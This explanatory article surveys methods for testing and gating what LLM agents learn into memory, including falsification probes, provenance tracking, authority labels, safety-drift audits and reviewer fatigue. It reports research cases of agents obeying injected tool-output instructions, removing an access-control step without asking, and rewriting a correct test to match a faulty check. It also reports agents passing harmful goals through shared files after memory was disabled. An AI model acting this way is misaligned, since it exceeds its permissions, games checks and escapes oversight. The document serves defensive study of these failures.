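The falsification probes are chosen to expose flaws in a lesson. Some are near the boundary of its precondition, and others resemble the original task but require different behaviour. The software selects probes from past tasks, varies the original task, or has a language model generate new ones. It discards any that the verifier cannot score reliably. With a budget of about eight probes, Tang and colleagues caught roughly twice as many bad lessons using targeted probes as using random ones.

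### Narrowing a lesson that is too broad

Some lessons fail only because they are too broad. In one case, an agent that managed a calendar learned to edit the existing event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". This raised its score on the target-transfer probes by 10.4 points out of 100, but the agent failed 3 of the 16 falsification probes. Some requests containing that word were actually about creating a second event, cancelling one or changing only a reminder.

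The gate then looks for a narrower precondition that would separate the successes from the failures. It scores the precondition by adding the share of successes it would exclude to the share of failures it would let through. The total for the calendar lesson was 0.07, so a narrower precondition could separate the cases almost perfectly. The refined lesson applied only when exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. Its gain fell to 7.6 points, but it failed no falsification probes and the gate committed it.

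Each lesson gets only one such attempt. Another candidate lesson was to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It sped up some tasks but failed 5 of 16 falsification probes, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. The separation score was 0.31, too low for a simple condition to fix the lesson, so the gate rejected it.

### How much did the gate help?

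In one run, the gate committed 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the usefulness test but failed an average of 22.8 per cent of their falsification probes. A gate that tested only usefulness would have committed these too. The committed lessons failed an average of 1.3 per cent of their probes. That rate should have been zero if each lesson faced exactly 16 probes and a single failure was enough to block it, so the run may not have used the standard settings.

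Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of the system at a time. They counted a committed lesson as harmful if it made the agent do worse on tasks that had not been used in deciding to commit it.

| Version of the system | Harmful lessons, as a share of those committed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 3.6% |
| No narrowing of lessons | 4.4% |
| No monitoring after the commit | 6.5% |
| No regression probes | 8.1% |
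| No target-transfer probes | 8.2% |
| A language model judges success, instead of a program | 9.4% |
| No falsification probes | 10.6% |
| Free-form notes instead of hypotheses | 11.3% |

Stating when a lesson applies mattered about as much as trying to refute it. The size of the falsification effect is a little uncertain because, according to one description, the version without falsification committed any lesson that improved the original task. If so, the researchers removed more than the falsification probes.

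Testing did not make the agent less capable. The full system completed 78.8 per cent of its goals in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, compared with 75.8 per cent without falsification probes and 74.1 per cent with a language model as judge. ACE, one of the methods that condensed household chores into lessons, reached 68.2 per cent with the same underlying model.

The language-model judge performed poorly, which limits where a shop could use this method. The experiments used websites, apps and simulated customer service, where a program can check a database to determine whether the agent succeeded, but few programs can determine whether a reply was tactful. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are now well behind the best. Newer models might propose fewer bad lessons or judge them better.

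Testing also takes a lot of computation. Trying 40 probes with and without a candidate lesson requires 80 attempts, and the agent may propose three candidates after each task. This is another reason to condense episodes in batches, since one lesson drawn from 50 conversations needs far fewer tests than 50 separate lessons.

### The refund lesson at the gate

The note about automatic refunds could not enter this gate as written, because it doesn't specify when it applies or what result it should produce. Suppose the agent restates it as a hypothesis: when a customer reports a problem with an order, refund the order without asking, so that the case closes with a refund. The shop supplies a verifier that compares each test case's outcome with what the customer wanted.

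In the eight target-transfer probes, customers want refunds for other broken items. Without the lesson, the agent loses two of these customers by repeatedly asking the same question. With the lesson, all eight get their refunds, so G is 2/8, or 0.25.

The falsification probes include a birthday present that is two days late, a lamp whose owner wants a replacement and a shelf with a missing screw. The agent wrongly gives refunds in six of the 16 probes, so P is 0.375. It also fails three of the 16 regression tasks, in which it used to arrange replacements, so D is about 0.19. The gate does not commit the lesson.

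In all the failures, though, the customer had not asked for a refund. The gate can therefore narrow the precondition to cases where the customer has already chosen a refund for the item. The revised lesson keeps the gain and causes no failures, so it passes. It is also close to what the customer with the broken lamp meant.

This result depends on the verifier. If the shop had scored each case by the customer's rating, an instant refund might have counted as a success even for the birthday present, because past refunds had earned good ratings. Someone at the shop has to decide what counts as success before the gate can test for it.

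### After the commit

A lesson that passes its tests may still fail later, so the software keeps watching it. Each time the agent uses a lesson, Tang and colleagues record whether its expected effect occurred and update a running score:

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × violation

Here violation is 1 if the lesson failed and 0 if it worked, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how long past failures count. The agent stops using a lesson whose score rises above 0.10. If ρ were 0.9, one failure would raise the score from 0 to exactly 0.10, and a second immediately after would raise it to 0.19 and retire the lesson. Committed lessons failed in 3.1 per cent of later uses with monitoring and 10.6 per cent without it.

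The software archives a retired lesson along with its probes, scores and record of failures. Someone who wants to know why the agent once refunded birthday presents can look up which tests the lesson passed. This helps with audits, but it means that retiring a lesson does not erase it.

Removing a bad lesson from an agent's memory does not repair other notes that the agent wrote while relying on it. Chen and colleagues recommend in their survey that developers freeze a suspect entry and record everything derived from it before deleting anything, because deletion could destroy the evidence needed to find the rest. A rollback then covers only the derived entries that the developers found. The survey found much research on blocking bad entries but little on repairing the entries derived from them, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

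### Contradictions and sources

Other gates examine a note's content or origin instead of its effects. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes write validation, in which the software compares each new note with a set of protected facts and rejects it if it contradicts any of them. The software would reject the note about automatic refunds, but only if the shop had already protected the rule "Always ask before issuing a refund".

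They also want the system to keep an unchangeable log of raw episodes and regularly correct its notes against that log. In their example, repeated summaries turn a liking for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food, and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. If each rewrite adds at most one unit of error, 1,000 rewrites could add 1,000 units. Correcting the notes every 20 rewrites would limit the growth to about 20 units at a time, assuming the corrections work.

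Lam and colleagues propose a design and hypotheses for others to test, but report no experiments. They acknowledge that checking every note would slow the agent down, and that a strict gate might reject true changes, such as a customer's new address.

Write validation would miss a false note that contradicts nothing. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) relies on provenance instead. Every entry has a digital signature that identifies its author, along with links to the earlier entries that influenced it, each rated by strength. An entry counts as untrusted if a chain of strong links leads back to an outside source, such as a web page. The agent may still read an untrusted entry but may not use it to justify a sensitive action, such as sending money.

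Signatures alone would not be enough. If the agent summarises a web page containing hidden instructions, the summary carries the agent's valid signature even though an attacker supplied the content. In scripted tests of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one kind and the full system stopped all three. In tests with a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent took the unsafe action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none of 20 with it.

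The system can lose track of an outside source when the agent rewrites a note many times. If the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30 per cent weaker than the one before, the fifth has a strength of 0.22. If a developer set the system to ignore links below 0.3, it would treat the fifth version as unconnected to the web page. A lower threshold would preserve the connection, but the system would also treat more notes as untrustworthy when the page had barely influenced them.

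A related approach records what each source has the authority to approve. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, in which agents lost this information when condensing their memories, and then took actions that nobody had authorised. Naming the source in the note's text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Separate authority labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to none over 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40 per cent.

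| Gate | What it checks | Evidence so far | Would it stop the note about refunds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests (Tang and colleagues) | What the agent does with the note | Tested where programs can check success | Yes, if the probes include customers who want something else |
| Write validation (Lam and colleagues) | Whether the note contradicts protected facts | A design | Only if the shop has protected a rule about asking |
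| Provenance (Ouyang and Hou) | Whether a sensitive action depends on an untrusted source | Tested, mostly with scripted attacks | Probably not, because it trusts what users say |
| Authority labels (AuthMem-Bench) | What the source was entitled to approve | Tested on 350 pairs | Yes, if the label limits the approval to the lamp |

Provenance and authority labels mainly guard against deception, while behavioural tests can also catch honest misunderstandings. The two could be used together, since a link to the raw episode would let a reviewer see why a lesson failed its tests.

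Chen and colleagues also want gates to check permission before usefulness, so that a lesson cannot gain broader authority merely by working well. That is a recommendation, but researchers have tested some of the survey's other admission rules. One gate required support for a new skill to come from several independent sources, and it blocked all 25 skills that a single attacker had planted. The researchers assumed that the gate could tell which records shared a source, and a group of attackers might be able to pass as independent sources. Another gate, ChainGuard, examines a new skill together with those already installed, because skills that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, a skill that reads customers' files and one that sends email might each pass a separate inspection, but together they could leak the files.

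### Reviewing what an agent dreams

Developers who use dreaming can already review its changes before they take effect. If the process leaves the old memory store unchanged, as the third-party guide describes, a developer can reject the changes by continuing to use the old one, or return to it later if the new one causes trouble.

Anthropic launched dreaming as a research preview, and developers had to request access. The announcement describes human review of the changes but no automatic test of how an agent behaves with its new notes, and it gives no figures for how many developers review changes or how often they reject them. The same launch included a separate grader that scores an agent's work against a written standard without seeing the agent's reasoning. A developer could perhaps use it to compare an agent's work with the old store and with the new one, though a language model did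 poorly as a judge in the experiments on lessons.

Reviewers would be more likely to catch errors like the shop's refund note if they saw each new note beside the passage it came from, and any test cases where the agent now behaves differently.

### Testing changed weights

Nobody can find the refund habit by inspecting an adapter, so developers have to compare the old and new versions of the model. The simplest comparison is a regression test, which repeats tasks that the old version could do. The retention rate in the Cortex experiments came from such a test.

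A regression test needs to cover more than the skill the developers were trying to improve. In Han's experiments, the version of Mistral-7B that scored best on users' lasting goals also mixed in another person's events, so it would have passed a test of goals alone.

An update needs separate safety tests, because training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this effect in models trained on ordinary instructions. A shop that trains its agent on polite conversations about lamps could therefore end up with a model that helps with requests the original would have refused.

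Their software, SafeTune, lets developers measure this before they deploy a model. It runs seven safety benchmarks on the old and new versions and averages the results:

average refusal rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) ÷ 7

Each r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses on one benchmark. A fall in the average is a sign that training has weakened the model's safeguards. A rise is not always good, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. SafeTune therefore also tests the model's general abilities and counts how often it refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

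Developers should also look at each of the seven results separately. If a model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests on every benchmark, and training cut this to 25 per cent on one, the average would fall only to 85 per cent. Seth and colleagues chose several benchmarks because audits of released models had found that results differed widely between benchmarks, even within one family of models.

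Tests can also look inside the model. As a model reads a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often search them for a pattern connected with refusal by comparing two averages:

refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

Suppose each average has only two numbers, (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0). If training moves the harmful average to (1.5, 1), the difference shrinks to (0.5, 0), so the model separates the two kinds of request only a quarter as strongly. Developers could notice this even if none of their test questions had yet produced a harmful answer.

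SafeTune includes tools for finding the refusal direction and the parts of the network involved in refusals. To check that a part matters, developers can switch it off, which is another ablation, and see whether the model refuses less. But researchers disagree about how cleanly safety separates from a model's other abilities. Seth and colleagues cite work that found no clean division, so a change in the refusal direction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is unsafe. Safety may also be affected by changes elsewhere in the model, even if the refusal direction stays the same.

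In research on unlearning, internal tests and a little further training both revealed signs that models had kept what they seemed to have forgotten. A shop could try both on a copy of its agent before accepting a claim that the refund habit was gone.

The survey by Chen and colleagues lists what developers should know before they accept changed weights, including the source of the training data, the version of the underlying model, the tasks and tools the update is meant for, the results of safety tests and how to return to the old version. It also recommends a canary evaluation, a safety check on the new version before developers rely on it widely. The survey does not describe a system that has shown all of these working together. Individual tests exist, but weights still lack an equivalent of the tested gate for notes, with fixed thresholds and a measured rate of harmful commits.

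### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a precedent for deciding beforehand which updates to allow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can introduce them. This is awkward for AI software that improves with new data, so the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, for which the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company might retrain a program that reads X-rays to work with another make of scanner, but it could not use the same plan to start diagnosing a different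 disease. The shop could similarly let the software commit new pickup points automatically once they pass their tests, but require a person to approve any lesson that affects when the agent spends money.

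## What can such tests miss?

The gate caught the refund lesson because the software could hold the lesson back during the tests, and because the tests included customers who wanted something other than a refund. But some memories influence an agent before any test begins, and whoever chooses the test cases won't think of every dangerous one. Testing notes one at a time can also miss harm that appears only as memory grows.

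### Memories that take effect before the gate

A new memory can guide behaviour long before consolidation finishes. Rats fear a chamber the day after receiving shocks there, while the memory still depends on the hippocampus. Machines can work the same way. The model in *Consolidator* (2026) has short-term and long-term memory. With suitable training, it recalled new information about 96 per cent of the time both before and after consolidation, though the researchers measured the two separately.

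The shop's agent can run into this problem if it reads the day's conversations directly, which is otherwise a good way to stay up to date between nightly consolidations. It might read the customer's remark about not needing to ask and refund another order that afternoon, before anyone has tested a lesson.

Some systems leave no pause. CLAM updates its summary after every session. *MoM* describes text memories that commit each entry on arrival, and others that consolidate as they write and overwrite the old version, so developers can't undo a mistake from the memory alone. Lin and colleagues mention a system that changes one grid of numbers at every update. To correct a fact in that grid, developers need evidence of which updates affected the fact's later recall.

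Developers can still create a pause where the method doesn't require one. They could freeze the memory of the copy that serves customers while a second copy learns from new sessions, and switch to the second copy each night only if it passes its tests. If testing takes two hours, a new fact waits 14 hours on average and up to 26. Each update also combines a whole day's changes, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failed test.

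Some memories can be put to use sooner than others. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that people expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow and a changed policy next week, without losing abilities that developers validated last month. The shop could accept a new address at once and hold back lessons about refunds. Abbas and colleagues also suggest letting a support assistant draft an explanation of a refund while forbidding it to issue the refund without a separate check. An untested memory could then affect what the assistant writes but could not cause a refund without that check.

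### Sixteen probes are a small sample

Suppose each falsification probe is an independent, random example of the cases a lesson might meet. Since one failure in 16 probes breaks the 5 per cent limit, the lesson passes only if every probe succeeds:

chance of passing = (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of cases in which the lesson really fails, and n is the number of probes.

| Real failure rate | Chance of passing 16 probes | Chance of passing 59 probes |
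|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 5% | 44% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.8% | Almost zero |

A lesson that fails in one case out of ten has almost a one-in-five chance of passing all 16 probes. After 16 successes, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 17 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below 5 per cent, we would need 59 probes without a failure.

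Tang and colleagues describe a stricter gate that uses this kind of reasoning. It compares its limits with statistical bounds on the failure rate instead of the observed rate. It also requires fresh probes after a lesson is narrowed, since a precondition designed around the old failures would pass the old tests. If the agent proposes three lessons at once and the shop wants 95 per cent confidence in all three together, each lesson needs 80 probes without a failure.

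Larger samples require more attempts and can lead to good lessons being rejected. Using 59 falsification probes would raise the number of attempts per lesson from 80 to 166, and a lesson that fails only 1 per cent of the time would still be rejected 45 per cent of the time. Allowing one failure in 93 probes gives the same assurance about the 5 per cent limit and would accept that lesson 76 per cent of the time.

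Because the smaller gate's probes are targeted, not random, a lesson that fails in 10 per cent of everyday cases may fail much more often in testing. This is the best argument for the smaller gate, but it also means that the percentages in the table don't apply to everyday use, and that a clean result covers only the kinds of problem the probes were designed to find.

### Cases that nobody thinks to test

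A note can do harm in situations that seem unrelated to the one in which it was written. In *The Memory Trap*, an agent running Opus 4.7 wrote a note after deleting a scratch file. In a later task, the note led it to remove a step that restricted access to stored files. The agent did this without asking in all 10 runs. Removing the step would have let every reader on the account open confidential safeguarding case files.

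In another example, Sonnet 5 repaired out-of-date software tests and wrote notes recommending the same fix in future. It then encountered a faulty fraud check that flagged a transaction only if every warning sign was present. With each of six such notes, it rewrote a correct test to match the faulty check. Without memory, it left the test's expected values unchanged in all 12 sessions.

Someone testing the note about the scratch file would probably try it on other files, not on access controls. The shop can rely less on such guesses by limiting what the agent can do as well as what it remembers. Requiring a person to approve any change to access controls would have stopped the agent, even if nobody had suspected the note.

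Deliberate attacks are harder to anticipate. Lin and colleagues explain that an attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory if the agent saves material from web pages or documents the attacker can influence. An entry can seem relevant and harmless when the agent saves it, then affect an action weeks later in a different session. A test at either moment covers only part of this process. Lin and colleagues therefore want provenance combined with limits on what the agent may do. They also describe a defence in which people audit candidate memories and then freeze the approved set. This protects the set from later entries, but the agent can't add new lessons until the next audit.

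### Small risks add up

If 1 per cent of committed lessons are harmful, and each is independent of the others, the chance of having at least one harmful lesson among 100 is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent

Tang and colleagues found that 3.6 per cent of the lessons their full system committed were harmful. At that rate, the shop should expect three or four harmful lessons, and the chance of at least one is 97 per cent. That chance stays below 5 per cent only if no more than about one committed lesson in 2,000 is harmful.

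A harmful lesson may affect few customers, and monitoring can retire it after repeated failures. But the calculation treats lessons as separate, and an agent may use several at once. A hundred lessons form 4,950 pairs, far too many to test each one thoroughly. Lin and colleagues cite work in which individually acceptable entries conflicted when an agent used them together. The order of consolidation can also change later behaviour, even if every experience behind the memory is valid.

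*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how harmless records can lead to an error when combined. An agent had processed two authorised emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. It summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that neither email supported.

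Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured this kind of harm by testing the whole memory as it grew. They ran an email agent on messages from Enron, an energy company approaching collapse. Problems accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive, so counting mistakes over time would have been misleading. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it save anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered safely and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored memory.

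Violations generally became more common as memory grew, even though nobody had attacked the agents. In simulated medical and university offices, some systems that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of 30 to 50 per cent. A system that favoured recent records often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. These rates exaggerate the everyday risk, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests produced lower rates but the same upward trend. The trend also mostly held when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount and content of the memory seemed to matter more than its order.

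The shop could use this method and run a fixed set of tests on a copy of the entire memory after every few commits. It could also check what the agent retrieves before each answer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a program to do this. It caught 97 to 98 per cent of violations in the simulated offices, but judging from its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

### When an agent learns from its own notes

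Errors can also spread when an agent treats its own past answers as evidence. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of which contained the same wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, a language model saw eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, from which the software never deleted anything.

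Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones, and only 8 in between, so an average over many agents would describe almost none of them well. Small early differences could decide the outcome. In each of two runs with the same model, seven of the first eight records it saw were false. In one run the model answered correctly anyway, and the store ended up 7 per cent false. In the other it repeated the error, and the store ended up 99 per cent false.

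A gate that admitted records only if they agreed with the majority made matters worse, leaving stores about 99 per cent false with every model. Once most records are wrong, such a gate rejects corrections. Labels showing each record's source helped only if they were related to whether the record was true.

True records from outside helped, especially early on. The next table gives the results of 15 runs for each schedule, in which the researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with true records.

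| When the true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 3 of 15 |
| Evenly spread | 5 of 15 |
| At the end | 6 of 15 |
| Never | 7 of 15 |

Such small groups give only a rough idea of the benefit's size, but the schedules ranked in the same order in a larger set of 220 runs per schedule. The experiment does not show how often real memory stores go wrong, because it began with mostly false records and chose among them at random. Switching from random choice to a search by similarity changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by as much as 50 percentage points.

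It would make sense for the shop to check the first few notes about a customer against the original conversations before later notes build on them. Agreement with existing memory is not enough unless people have checked that memory against something else.

### Changes that developers cannot read

When a memory is stored in a model's weights, developers can only infer what an update changed by observing the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran tests for unintended changes on Cortex. Such tests are easier to design for an update that adds a fact about one person than for one that gives the model a new personality, because a personality is meant to affect conversations on every topic.

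The tests also have to use the version of the model that customers will use. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which compressing a model's temporary internal state changed which requests it refused, although its ability to predict text barely changed. A safety test on the uncompressed version could have missed the change in refusals.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's current answers can guarantee that it will behave safely after an update. Nobody knows how often ordinary training produces models that pass such tests but become unsafe when updated. Repeating the tests after each update limits how long a problem can go unnoticed, and keeping earlier versions makes it easier to reverse.

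The main advantage of storing memories as text rather than in weights is that a bad note is easier to trace and delete. Being able to read the notes helps less than it might seem. Anyone could read the note about the scratch file, but few would have predicted that it would make an agent remove access controls.

### Memory outside the store

A gate on the memory store misses anything an agent saves elsewhere. *Memorix* (2026) lists other places that agents read from in later sessions, including instruction files, copies of documents, proposed code changes, unfinished results and tool output. If the shop's agent writes "Customer has approved automatic refunds" in an order's comments, it may read the claim there next week, even though the gate rejected the same sentence as a note.

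Turning off the agent's memory tool may not solve this. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory tool. Some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

Developers can look for such routes by giving an agent one conversation and then testing it in a fresh session without the transcript. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses this method to find claims that survive in a user's profile, a general memory file or a saved skill. Only files can carry information between the two sessions, so the researchers know where to look. Lin and colleagues report that the saved notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had, and that editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

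The shop can therefore treat every place the agent can write to and later read from as part of the agent's memory. It could clear temporary files after each session and send permanent ones through the gate. It can't clear the comments on orders, because its staff need them, but it could require the agent to treat those comments as information about a customer, never as permission to spend money.

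### Reviewers get tired

Tang and colleagues' gate can't test a lesson about how to comfort an upset customer, because no program can check the result. In their results, harmful updates were rarest in school mathematics, at 1.9 per cent, and most common in memory for long conversations, at 13.1 per cent. They attribute the lower risks in mathematics and coding to clearer automatic checks, so the lessons that most need a person's judgement may also be among the riskiest.

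People can become less careful as they review more. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. The code did not get shorter, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

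The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, since the agents received updates during those seven months and their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests that some were looking less closely.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how fatigue could affect a reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum reliability of 20 per cent. When that number was 25, sending the reviewer all 125 of an agent's proposed actions let 57 per cent of the risky ones through. Sending only the 64 per cent that looked riskiest let 42 per cent through. This result follows from the assumed decline and does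 not measure real people, but it shows how asking for more reviews could make a system less safe.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this kind of overload can go unnoticed long before anything fails. As one remedy, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, removing approval targets, and making sure reviewers don't benefit from approving actions. It also suggests tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person look at long runs of approvals.

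Abbas and colleagues would reserve human review for cases where the expected reduction in harm justifies its cost. Suppose a review costs £2, and one refund in ten is an error that would cost the shop £40. A fresh reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the errors saves an average of £2.80 per review, but a tired reviewer who catches 40 per cent saves £1.60, which is less than the review costs.

Reviewing memory can use people's attention more efficiently than reviewing actions, because one lesson about refunds may affect 500 orders. A reviewer could spend half an hour on that lesson, with the original conversations and failed probes at hand, instead of glancing at 500 requests. But if the reviewer misses a mistake in the lesson, the agent may repeat it 500 times, so the shop would still need to check a sample of the refunds.
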